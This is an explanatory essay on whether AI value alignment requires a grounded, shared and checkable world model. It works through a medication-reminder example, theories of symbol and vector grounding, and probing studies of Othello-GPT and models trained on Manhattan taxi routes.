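# Grounding AI systems in a shared, checkable model of the world

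## The question and the terms it needs

A world model represents how things are and how they change, including in response to actions, and can be used to make predictions. An AI system is grounded in a shared, checkable world model when its internal states are about real things, people and the system can rely on the same model of those things, and someone other than the system can detect errors in it. This is a topic in AI safety because some researchers think a machine cannot reliably act on human values unless it first represents the world in terms that people share.

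The idea of a world model predates artificial intelligence. Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world and use them to try out actions before taking them, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The paper reports that AI researchers still disagree about what a world model is, what it should predict and how to build one.

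### The pill example

Suppose someone tells a machine to "make sure my grandmother takes her heart pills". The machine could be a text assistant, whose only contact with her home is through messages, or a home robot with a camera and an arm. On a given evening, someone may send a message saying she took the pill, the pill may leave the box, and she may swallow it, but only swallowing it can help her heart.

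Each of these can happen without the others. The grandmother can write "yes, taken" while the pill is still in the box, because she misremembers or wants to be left alone. She can take the pill out and leave it on the table. She can also swallow a pill tonight that she took out of the box on Monday. Mason, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Technologies for Medication Adherence Monitoring and Technology Assessment Criteria*, call this last case "pocket dosing" and list it among the reasons electronic pill bottles miscount. They also list "curiosity openings", in which a patient opens the bottle and takes nothing.

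The text assistant receives only the message directly and has to infer the rest from words. Research on text agents also separates what an agent receives from what it has to infer. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) defines the "state" as the contents of the agent's prompt: the task, a few recent observations and actions, the current observation and the available actions. The simulated environment has a separate internal state, which no model in the study sees. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) likewise represents actions and observations as strings of ordinary language, and uses a shortened history of the exchange in place of the agent's beliefs about the hidden state.

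The gap between the pills people say they take and the pills they actually take depends on who is asked and how. Highton, Funnell and colleagues (2025), in *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes*, estimate that self-reports overstate pill-taking by 10–20% compared with objective methods. *Goal attainment, medication adherence and guideline adherence in the treatment of hypertension* (2025), a review of Irish research, cites a study that found a much wider gap. Of 55 people who said they took their blood-pressure pills, urine tests confirmed it for 36.5%. The group was small, but an assistant that had only their messages would have been wrong about most of them.

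The robot is better placed because its camera can watch the box and its arm can open it and hand over the pill. The robot must still infer whether she swallows it, since the camera shows little more than her hand going to her mouth. Mason and colleagues describe a similar device. Motion sensors start a video recording when the patient approaches, the device releases a pill when it recognises an arm raised to drink, and a scale registers whether the pill has gone. They still conclude that the device cannot detect ingestion.

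A sensor inside the pill, which sends a signal on contact with stomach fluid, comes closer, with a detection rate between 95% and 99.1% in experiments. *Ingestible Sensors and Medication Adherence* (2020) describes a trial with a painkiller in which the sensors recorded 112 ingestions, while the pill count at the end implied 134. The trial reported this as 84% accuracy, which assumes that all 134 pills were swallowed. The 22 unrecorded pills could have been swallowed without a successful signal, or removed from the bottle and not swallowed, and the two totals are not enough to tell which.

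### States, actions, transitions and rewards

The Markov decision process, the standard formalism used in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), makes these distinctions exact. It has a set of states S and a set of actions A. A transition function T(s'|s,a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s' if the system takes action a in state s. A reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and higher numbers are better. The states, the actions and T make up the world model, which describes what will happen, and R describes how much it matters.

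*OpenWorldLib* (2026) instead counts a reward model as one of the three parts of a world model, along with the transition model and an observation model, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. Keeping the reward outside the world model lets us ask whether a machine was wrong about the facts or about what people want.

Here is the pill with two states and two actions. The numbers are invented.

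| State now | Action | Probability that the next state is "not swallowed" | Probability that the next state is "swallowed" | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not swallowed | Wait | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Not swallowed | Remind | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Swallowed | Wait | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swallowed | Remind | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The deduction of 0.1 represents the nuisance of a reminder. Suppose the system looks one step ahead and counts 1 for ending in "swallowed" and 0 for ending in "not swallowed". If she has not swallowed the pill, a reminder is worth −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.5, so the system should remind her. If she has swallowed it, a reminder is worth 1.9 and waiting is worth 2, so the system should wait.

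The right action therefore depends on a state that neither machine observes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* says that the true state is usually hidden, and that an agent needs a belief about it that it updates with each observation. Here, the belief is b, the probability the system gives to "swallowed". A reminder gains 0.2 if she has not swallowed the pill and loses 0.1 if she has, so it is worth sending when 0.2(1 − b) is greater than 0.1b, or when b is below two thirds. An assistant that treats "yes, taken" as certain has b = 1 and stays silent, while one that gives the message a 60% chance of being right has b = 0.6 and sends another reminder. The two assistants have the same T and R and differ only in how they infer the state from a message.

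The table also has a defect that better probability estimates would not fix. A second reminder might lead a forgetful woman to take a second pill, but the table has no row for a double dose because the model has only two states. A world model's ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties it distinguishes, and every ontology leaves something out. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise warns against equating a world model with a perfect simulator or a complete account of reality.

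The survey does require that the model predict the effects of particular actions, which separates a world model from other predictors. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) applies the same test to video, so a system that generates plausible footage of the future does not qualify on that basis alone. A convincing clip of an old woman taking a pill is little help in predicting what this woman will do if the robot holds out a glass of water.

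### Language models, human feedback and value alignment

The text assistant runs on a language model, which receives text broken into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal connection strengths, called weights, to make that token more probable. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage, called pre-training, exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The formula has no term for pills or grandmothers, so if the model comes to represent anything about them, it does so because that helps it predict what people write.

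Developers then tune the model on human judgements. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. These scores are for text, whereas the R in the table depends on what has happened to the pill. A rater may well prefer "did you see her swallow it?" to "good, she has taken it", but can't see the pillbox. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another method for mathematics and code, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks that demand factual correctness. A text assistant has no comparable way to verify what happened in the grandmother's kitchen.

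Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with what people value. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 articles and finds that researchers roughly agree on this, but that their definitions are diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, because values vary with the context and the people concerned. The pill example shows why a single number per row may be too little. The grandchild wants the grandmother to be healthy, while she may want to stop taking a drug that makes her dizzy, and the table does not record whose wishes its rewards represent. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by using rewards "as a proxy for values". McKinlay and colleagues also separate reasoning about what is the case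 from reasoning about what to do. World models belong to the first kind, but the articles in their survey focus more on the second.

### Grounded, shared and checkable

Writers on AI use "grounding" for at least five different connections, from the link between a word and its object to the link between a claim and a cited document. People who demand a grounded world model mean the first sense, in which something in the machine is about this pill and this woman. A model is shared when people and the machine can rely on the same picture of the situation. It is checkable when someone other than the system can test it against something independent of the system, and the test could show it wrong. Meeting one of these requirements does not guarantee meeting the others.

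A robot that has watched the grandmother for a year might predict, with few errors, whether she will swallow tonight's pill. The prediction comes from many thousands of numbers in a neural network, and nobody in the family can tell whether those numbers represent the pill, the glass or how tired she looks. This model is accurate but private. The family can test its forecasts against a better record of what she swallowed, but they cannot use it to reason or notice that it leaves out the dizziness. Such a case is plausible. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that weaker interpretability can be acceptable in a model built for prediction if its forward simulation is accurate and controllable.

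People can also agree and be wrong. In *Self-reported versus ‘true’ adherence in heart failure patients* (Nieuwenhuis, Jaarsma and colleagues, 2012), all 37 patients said they "always" took their heart medication as prescribed. Their bottles had a chip in the cap that recorded each opening, and the researchers counted a patient as adherent if the record showed at least 88% of the prescribed doses, or the correct dose on at least 88% of days. By that standard, 28 of the 37 were adherent. One of the other nine was due 268 tablets over 134 days, and the record showed 198.

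The comparison is rough because the questionnaire covered the preceding week, while the caps recorded the following months, 114 days on average. A patient could have answered truthfully and missed pills later. A cap can also open without anyone taking a pill, as the researchers concede. Even so, a nurse, a patient and a text assistant who all relied on the questionnaires would have shared the same picture of the months ahead, and it would have been false for about a quarter of the patients. Their picture would still have been about real pills, since a representation can be about something and still describe it wrongly.

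A model can also be checkable without ever being checked. Some older versions of these caps store their record until somebody transfers it to a computer with a small reader, and Mason and colleagues found few reports of clinics that had used monitoring data in routine care. The home robot might keep a dated log of every pill for a year, and any nurse could compare it with a urine test, but perhaps no nurse ever does. The log is still checkable, though it may have been wrong since the first week. One comparison would not fully settle whether it is accurate, since Highton and colleagues find no gold standard for measuring pill-taking and recommend combining several methods.

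A model can have the first two properties without the third. If the robot and a daughter both watched the grandmother swallow a pill last spring, they may agree that she took it and be right. But if nobody kept a recording or a count of the pills, and the drug has since left her blood, an outsider has nothing left to test.

### The precondition claim

The disputed claim is that reliable value alignment requires a grounded, shared and checkable world model. Rane and colleagues defend a version of this claim about sharing. They argue that what a person values depends on the concepts that person uses to understand a situation, so concept alignment, in which person and machine agree on those concepts, is a prerequisite for value alignment. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) recommends aligning concepts before attempting to align values. The broader claim adds that the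 shared model must be about real things and that outsiders must be able to test it.

A precondition is necessary but need not be sufficient, so a robot with a faultless model of the grandmother, the pill and her dizziness could still force the pill on her without refuting the claim. The word "reliable" matters because a machine can do what people want by luck, or only while circumstances resemble its training. A machine that kept doing what people value, in new circumstances as well as familiar ones, without a model of this kind would refute the claim. A text assistant that managed the pills well for years using only messages would be a candidate, but whether it refuted the claim would depend on what it had come to represent.

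## Grounding: how a representation comes to be about something

When the grandmother writes "yes, taken", numbers inside the text assistant change and it stops sending reminders. Those numbers might represent her pill, or only patterns in the words people use about pills. This is an instance of the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols inside a machine could refer to things in the world without a person to interpret them.

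### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the problem in 1990 with an older kind of AI in mind, programs that rearranged symbols according to rules handwritten by programmers. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, could move virtual blocks in response to typed English, but its symbol for "block" stood for a block only because Winograd had set it up that way. Harnad's example was a learner who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads the learner to more Chinese words, but never to the things they name.

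Modern language models work with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so a vector is less arbitrary than the characters in a dictionary. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) argue that Harnad's question still arises. The vector grounding problem is how a vector could be about a pill and not merely related to other vectors.

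The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the worry its best-known modern form in 2020. They imagined two English speakers on separate islands who telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. The octopus knows no English and has no experience of the things the messages describe. Bender and Koller argue that when it sends the signals for "coconut", only the reader gives them meaning.

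They also predicted that the octopus would fail on unfamiliar requests, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often give plausible answers to questions like that, so Coelho Mollo and Millière use a version in which the castaways may never notice the switch. Fluent answers then prove nothing either way, and the argument has to rest on what connects the signals to coconuts. It can be written out like this:

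1. The system receives only signs (characters, telegraph signals or tokens) and the patterns in which they occur.
2. Patterns among signs do not by themselves connect any sign to a thing in the world.
3. Apart from the interpretations of human readers, nothing else connects the system's signs to things.
4. A sign has a meaning that is independent of its readers only if something other than their interpretations connects it to a thing.
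5. So the system's signs have no meaning that is independent of their readers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière call this independent kind of meaning "intrinsic". If ants happened to trace the word "pill" in the sand, the word would have only extrinsic meaning, because it would mean something only to someone who could read it. They say a state inside a language model could be about pills even if the model had no mind and no idea what truth is, so their question is narrower than whether the model understands anything. They also set aside Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, which ties an expression to what a speaker intends to communicate.

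### Five notions of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of "grounding", and the table applies each of them to a representation of "pill".

| Notion | What the representation of "pill" connects to | What the connection leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The pill in tonight's compartment of the box | Nothing about where it leads, though a theory must say what makes the connection |
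| Sensorimotor | The robot's stored image of a white disc, and the grip it uses to pick one up | Why the image is an image of a pill |
| Relational | Other words, such as "tablet" and "swallow", and inferences such as "if she took a pill, she took something" | What any of those words refer to |
| Communicative | An understanding between the assistant and the grandmother, after a question or two, that "my pill" means the heart pill and not the vitamin | What the representations on each side refer to |
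| Epistemic | An entry in a drug database that gives the dose | What the words in the entry refer to |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to something that is not itself a representation. Each of the other notions connects the representation of "pill" to another representation, and we can then ask how that one comes to be about something. An assistant that looks up the dose in a database before it answers has epistemic grounding, which is useful, but this connects its answer only to more text.

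The argument also applies to Harnad's own sensorimotor solution, which links symbols to two kinds of sensory representation. Some preserve the shape an object projects onto the sensors, and others pick out the features that members of a category share. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this connects symbols to sensory states without explaining how those states connect to the world. Resemblance would not by itself explain why the robot's image is about the pill, because a white disc also resembles a shirt button.

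They allow an exception for logical words. The meaning of "and" may consist entirely in the inferences it permits, so a model that learned those inferences from text could know the word's whole meaning. "Pill" is different because it refers to physical objects. They also accept that communicative grounding matters once words refer to things, since two people can use the same word for different things until they clear up the misunderstanding.

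### Information, selection and error

The published version of the paper gives two conditions for referential grounding, which a revision from June 2025 defends at length. An internal state must carry information about something in the world through a causal chain. It must also have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. Philosophers first developed theories of this kind, called selection-based or teleosemantic theories of content, to explain how brain states can be about food or predators.

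Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke. More generally, a state s carries information about a condition F when P(F|s) differs from P(F) and a causal connection explains the difference. Every effect carries some information of this sort about its cause, so the theories also require that the system use the state because of the information it carries, as an animal might run from a fire because it smells smoke.

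That still leaves no room for error. Suppose a state s in the text assistant switches on exactly when the grandmother writes "yes, taken", and that she has swallowed the pill on 60% of those evenings, compared with 50% of evenings overall (these numbers are also invented). Then s carries a little information about swallowing, but far more about the message, because P(message|s) = 1. It also correlates perfectly with the mixed condition "she swallowed the pill, or misremembered, or wants to be left alone", if those are the only reasons she writes it. If s were about whatever it matched best, it would be right every evening, including the evening when the pill is still on the table.

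To call s wrong on that evening, we need a reason why s is supposed to match the swallowing and not the message, and the history of selection is meant to provide one. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but hearts exist today because earlier hearts kept their owners alive by pumping blood. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, so a heart is defective if it fails to pump but not if it is quiet. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same reasoning to cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Natural selection preserved those cells because they responded to real edges, so they misrepresent the scene when they fire where there is no edge, as they can in an illusion called Kanizsa's triangle.

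If training preserved s because it helped the assistant answer correctly about whether people had swallowed their pills, then s has the function of carrying information about swallowing. In that case, s is wrong when the pill is on the table, even though it matches the message.

This makes history essential, with an odd consequence that Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. They imagine an untrained language model whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained one. Although the two models give the same answers, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that only the trained one has states that refer to anything, because nothing in the untrained model's past makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even a short period of fine-tuning would begin to change that.

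The duplicate would also respond to every future message just as the trained model does, so it would be equally reliable. If reference depends on history in this way, it isn't strictly necessary for reliable behaviour. This exception hardly matters in practice, since nobody will obtain a working language model by chance, but it means that anyone arguing for grounded world models has to explain what grounding contributes beyond good behaviour.

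### What pre-training and fine-tuning contribute

On this account, a language model can meet the information condition because the people who wrote its training text live in the world and write about it. Even word order can reflect the order of events, as in Caesar's "veni, vidi, vici". The model's connection to pills is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium. They can still think and talk about it because other people have passed on what they know. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as one more link in such a chain, in answer to the claim that only a reader's interpretation connects the system's signs to things.

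It is harder to show that a model's states have the function of carrying this information. The immediate task in pre-training is to predict the next token, and success depends only on tokens. A state could have a further function if it helps with prediction by tracking something outside language, or if later training rewards something besides prediction.

Their clearer case is fine-tuning. They describe a simplified version in which human judges prefer whichever answer contains more truth and less falsehood. This training preserves internal states that help produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. They suggest that training for helpfulness and harmlessness works similarly, because whether advice helps or harms someone depends on what happens when that person follows it. The argument applies only to subjects on which the judges insisted on accuracy.

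The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states are about anything, since pre-training produces most of the model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that ability and reference are separate matters. A simple animal can have internal states about its surroundings, while a complicated machine with impressive outputs might have none. Their distinction seems right, but it means that fine-tuning could make a model's states be about something while barely changing what the model can do.

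Their argument about pre-training is more tentative. People can report one fact in many ways, such as "she took the pill", "the tablet's gone down" or "yes, taken". A model could memorise these sentences separately, or it could develop an internal state for the fact they share and use it to predict all of them. The second strategy needs fewer parameters, so training should tend to favour it.

The evidence they cite comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. Its training included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Nanda and colleagues later found directions in its internal activity that corresponded to whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's discs or held one of the opponent's. When they altered that activity so that a disc changed owner, the model's predictions changed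 to fit the altered board. The model was therefore using these states to predict moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn against extending the result too far, because Othello, unlike ordinary conversation, has fixed rules and few things to represent. They expect prediction alone to ground a model's states only in limited domains.

### Direct and indirect grounding

Harnad (2023) disagreed in *Vector Grounding?*, a reply to the abstract of the paper's first version. He said he had only skimmed the rest. His reply depends on a distinction between direct and indirect grounding. A word is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the thing it refers to, and indirectly grounded for someone who learns it through other words. Most words need only indirect grounding. Harnad cites research on the structure of dictionaries, which found that about 1,000 grounded words are enough to define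 all the rest. But a learner must acquire those first words without relying on definitions, or the definitions would be circular.

This counts against the uranium example, because someone who has never seen uranium has handled stones and metal and felt heat, and can build on those experiences. Harnad similarly argues that blind people understand what sighted people tell them about colour because they ground it in their own experiences. A language model has no starting set of this kind. Harnad thinks a robot might acquire one if it could learn to recognise and handle the relevant things, provided that its abilities approached a human's in all areas.

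In a blog post after publication, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede part of this, calling a language model's complete dependence on people's contact with the world a substantial difference from the biological case. They can still reply that, on their account, the chain can start in one system and end in another. The dictionary research shows how small a starting set can be, but not that the set has to belong to the system whose words are in question.

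The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Harnad asks what words could mean to the machine, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether its states are about anything. The text assistant may have states about pills in Coelho Mollo and Millière's sense, but it fails Harnad's test because it could not pick out the pill on the grandmother's table.

### Whether training selects for facts or beliefs

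*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) raises a different objection, about what training rewards. It says that selection-based theories became credible by explaining animals without language, whose internal states evolved because they helped the animals do things like feed and flee. An animal that misidentifies its food goes hungry. Training, by contrast, selects a language model for producing adequate language, and Cojocariu argues that the model's connection to the world is merely derived from that of the people who rate its answers. On his view, grounding belongs to organisms, which encounter a world that matters to them.

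A representation can have meaning even if it borrows that meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish between the source of a representation's meaning and whether it has any, and people also learn much of what they know from others. Cojocariu can reply that a person's borrowing rests on direct contact with other things, which is close to Harnad's point.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, makes a more precise objection from within the selection-based approach, which requires a history of selection. It argues that pre-training gives a model states that represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings, which may not be true.

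The example of the grandmother's pills shows why this is difficult to answer. Suppose the raters all wrongly believe that patients must take a certain heart pill with food. They will rate an answer that repeats their mistake above a correct one. States that track the facts earn the same ratings as states that track the raters' beliefs when the raters are right, but lower ratings when they are wrong, so training favours states that track beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière's simplified example avoids the problem by assuming that the judges prefer the more truthful answer.

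The objection is strongest when raters can't check the facts, as with the pill in the kitchen. It is weaker when the test is running the model's code or having a robot try to pick up a glass, because the result then doesn't depend on what a rater believes. The case for grounding is therefore stronger for some kinds of training than for others, and one language model may have some states that refer to things and others that reflect only what people think about them.

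*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can have abilities relevant to the world, including understanding, without having states directed at the world, and suggests that whether it has such states may matter less than it seems. If this is correct, anyone who thinks value alignment needs a grounded world model must explain why tracking well-informed human beliefs would not be enough.

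Cojocariu also concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful command of language. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account implies something similar, because the lucky duplicate would pass every test that the trained model passes. A conversation with the assistant therefore will not settle whether its states are about the pill. On a theory that depends on history, the evidence has to include how training went and what it rewarded, along with experiments on internal states, like those on Othello-GPT.

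### Referential profiles

All of this treats reference as a link between a single representation and a single thing. The physicist Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks this is too simple. We credit other people with referring to Paris because they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections, and return to the same topic later, since we can't look inside their heads for a link between the word and the city. Rhee uses the term "referential profile" for the whole collection of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, uses and corrections through which an expression comes to be about its subject.

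Interpreting "the pill" requires a profile of this kind. In a message about the grandmother's evening it means the heart tablet, while in a conversation about the 1960s it probably means the contraceptive. A single fixed link between word and object would not explain how anyone tells which is meant. Rhee argues that training converts the traces such profiles leave in language into numerical relations among a model's weights and activations. On this account, any reference a language model has derives from human practice by way of text and lacks the perception and memory that contribute to a person's profile.

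Rhee builds on philosophers who hold that words inherit their reference. In Rhee's summary, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text a model learns from is more than bare strings, because people have long used those words to refer to things. Koch argues that a model's use of a name can refer to Napoleon much as ours can, because both continue a chain of uses that goes back to him. This could explain how a model's words refer without appealing to a history of selection. Rhee objects that it does not explain how the model selects the right profile in context, which the numerical relations are supposed to explain.

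The profile account improves on the single-link picture, but it still depends on the link to human practice. Much of whatever profile a language model has consists of relations between words, and relations alone cannot determine what the words are about.

### Why matching structure does not fix reference

In Othello, for example, the game starts with two white discs on one diagonal of the central four squares and two black discs on the other, so the starting position looks the same after a 180-degree rotation. The rules treat all directions alike, so every legal game also remains legal after the rotation, which swaps d3 with e6 and every other square with its opposite. A model could therefore learn the structure of legal games perfectly without learning anything that settles whether "d3" refers to d3 or to e6. It refers to d3 because the people who wrote the game records used "d3" for that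 square.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a general version of this point around 1980, in what philosophers call his model-theoretic argument. An interpretation I assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. Take any rule π that swaps the objects around, and build a second interpretation I* as follows:

- I*(name) = π(I(name))
- I*(predicate) = the set of all π(x) where x is in I(predicate)

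The object that I assigns to a name belongs to the set that I assigns to a predicate exactly when the swapped object belongs to the swapped set. So every simple sentence has the same truth value under I and I*. The same holds for longer sentences built from simple ones, including those with "all" and "some".

Suppose π swaps the grandmother's pill with her water glass and leaves everything else unchanged. Under I*, "the pill" refers to the glass, and "is in the box" applies to an object x exactly when π(x) is in the box. Since π maps the glass to the pill, "The pill is in the box" is still true exactly when the pill is in the box. Even if an assistant got every such sentence right, its success would fit both interpretations equally well.

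More text does not help, because the same swap works on any sentence we add. Putnam applied this argument even to theories of reference. Suppose we add the sentence "'pill' refers to the things that cause people to say 'pill'". The word "cause" can be reinterpreted too, so the new sentence is also true under the swapped scheme. David Lewis and other critics objected that a causal theory says causation itself connects the word to the thing, whether or not anybody has written a sentence about it.

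The reply seems correct, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's account can use it. However well the swapped interpretation fits the sentences, the pill and the glass play different parts in how people came to write about pills. Coelho Mollo and Millière say little about the worry over whether content is determinate, which they consider misguided if theories of content are scientific theories that explain how a system behaves. I* explains people's behaviour poorly, since the grandmother swallows the pill and not the glass.

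Causes and selection narrow the options, but not always to one. As in the objection about raters' beliefs, one training history can fit two accounts of what a state was selected to track. In some experiments, a language model's internal arrangement of colours or places resembles the real one. This resemblance is evidence about the structure the model has learned, but showing what that structure represents requires a further argument about causes or history.

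### Reference without truth

A state can refer to something and still be false. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that accuracy does not decide whether a model's states are grounded, so a model that sometimes makes things up can still have states about the world. Their account requires that error be possible, since a state whose function is to track something can fail to do so.

They also raise the possibility that a model's states refer to features of the world that people have no concept for. Such a model might be grounded and accurate but still of little use to a family trying to understand what it represents. In their blog post they call such contents "alien" and suggest that the unusual way language models learn could produce them.

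Suppose the text assistant meets every condition in this section. Training has given it a state whose function is to track whether someone has taken their medicine, and the grandmother's message connects that state to the pill she was due to take tonight. If she writes "yes, taken" because she is remembering yesterday's pill, the assistant will wrongly represent tonight's pill as taken.

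## What systems trained only on text learn about the world

A system that learns to predict people's sentences can also learn something about the world those sentences describe. For example, neighbouring towns share train lines, weather and local news, so writers tend to mention them together more often than distant towns. A program could count how often town names occur near each other and use the counts to draw a rough map, even if nobody had described one. In *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, Gatti et al. (2022) point to evidence that models built from word co-occurrences recover some properties of real maps.

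Text is a biased record because writers leave out what readers already know. Few people bother to write that a banana is yellow. When some early language models guessed the colours of everyday objects, their guesses matched word frequencies more closely than they matched human ratings, although GPT-3 and PaLM later did much better.

### What a probe can show

Each layer of a neural network converts its input into a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from those activations, without changing the network. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations x by a table of weights W and turns the resulting scores into probabilities, written p = softmax(Wx).

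Suppose researchers want to know whether the text assistant represents the grandmother's pill as swallowed. They record its activations on 1,000 evenings for which they have a reliable record of whether she swallowed it. They train a probe, a simple classifier, on 800 evenings and test it on the other 200. If the probe does much better than guessing, the activations contain information about the pill in a form the probe can extract.

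If the grandmother's messages are accurate nine evenings in ten, a probe that detects only the message will be right about the pill 90% of the time. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself from traces of the input that remain in the activations. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

The network may also contain the information without using it. To test this, researchers alter the activations until the probe gives a different reading, then check whether the network's output changes to match. This can show that the network uses the information, but not what the information is about, because the same structure could match more than one thing.

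### Directions, colours and board positions

Some of the early evidence came from colour words. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared language models' representations of these words with CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They found that the geometry of the representations corresponded to that of CIELAB in BERT, an early language model that had never processed an image.

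Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked whether a text-only model could connect the structure it learned from text to a simple world. They used prompts to teach models how words for directions and colours mapped onto that world, such as a grid for directions. *Grounding and Distinguishing Conceptual Vocabulary Through Similarity Learning in Embodied Simulations* (2023) gives the example of learning "left" to help ground "right". Patel and Pavlick's models learned the concepts in the prompts and appeared to generalise to several others. They suggest that a model may learn enough structure from text to be grounded with a small amount of further data.

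Directions show why a few examples might be enough. Suppose a model has learned from text that left and right are opposites, as are up and down, and that the two pairs are at right angles. It can then work out where "right" is from one example of "left". "Up" could still be either of two directions, so the model needs a second example to determine which. However, the experiment is a limited test of grounding, because people supplied the examples and a grid in a text prompt is itself a string of symbols.

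Othello allowed a stricter test because researchers can calculate the exact position of every disc from the moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) encoded each move as one of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. They trained one version of Othello-GPT on games from a collection of about 140,000 played in championships, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

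The network trained on random games gave an illegal move as its first choice 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without the games that opened on square C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares in every layer, which was not much better than their result on an untrained network with random weights. Slightly more complex probes, with two layers, were wrong on 1.7% of squares in the best layer of the network trained on random games, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

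Li and colleagues also changed the activations so that the probe read a different state for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves for the altered board, using 1,000 ordinary positions and 1,000 that no legal game could reach. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors for the ordinary positions and 0.06 for the impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the intervention. The results for the impossible positions are especially good evidence, since the network could not have memorised moves for them.

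Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the linear probes had failed because they looked for each disc's colour, whereas the network encodes whether it belongs to the current player or the opponent. Let r be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then r × t, where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add r and t but cannot multiply them, so it cannot recover the colour from them. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers tested for different variables from those the network encodes.

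The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report matching the models' features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and finding that the models had learned similar features.

### Predicting a taxi's turns

A network can predict legal moves without knowing much about the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players continue until all seven columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

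The researchers built a more realistic test from a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Using the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, they generated three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. Each route became a sequence with the origin, the destination, a series of turns such as "N" or "SW", and an end marker. They trained networks to predict the next token and never gave them the map.

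The networks did well on the usual tests. Nearly all of their first-choice turns were legal, and a linear probe could usually identify the current intersection. For journeys missing from the training data, 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks kept track of intersections consistently. Suppose one taxi goes north and then east, another goes east and then north, and both reach the same corner with the same destination. The same continuations are then legal for both. A network that allows "west, north" after the first route but not after the second has failed to treat the two positions as the same. They called this test compression. A second test, distinction, checked whether the network allowed different continuations after routes that led to different places. In both tests, a network counted as allowing a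 continuation if it gave each turn a probability above 1%.

| Test | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe identifies current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, share of true differences found | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
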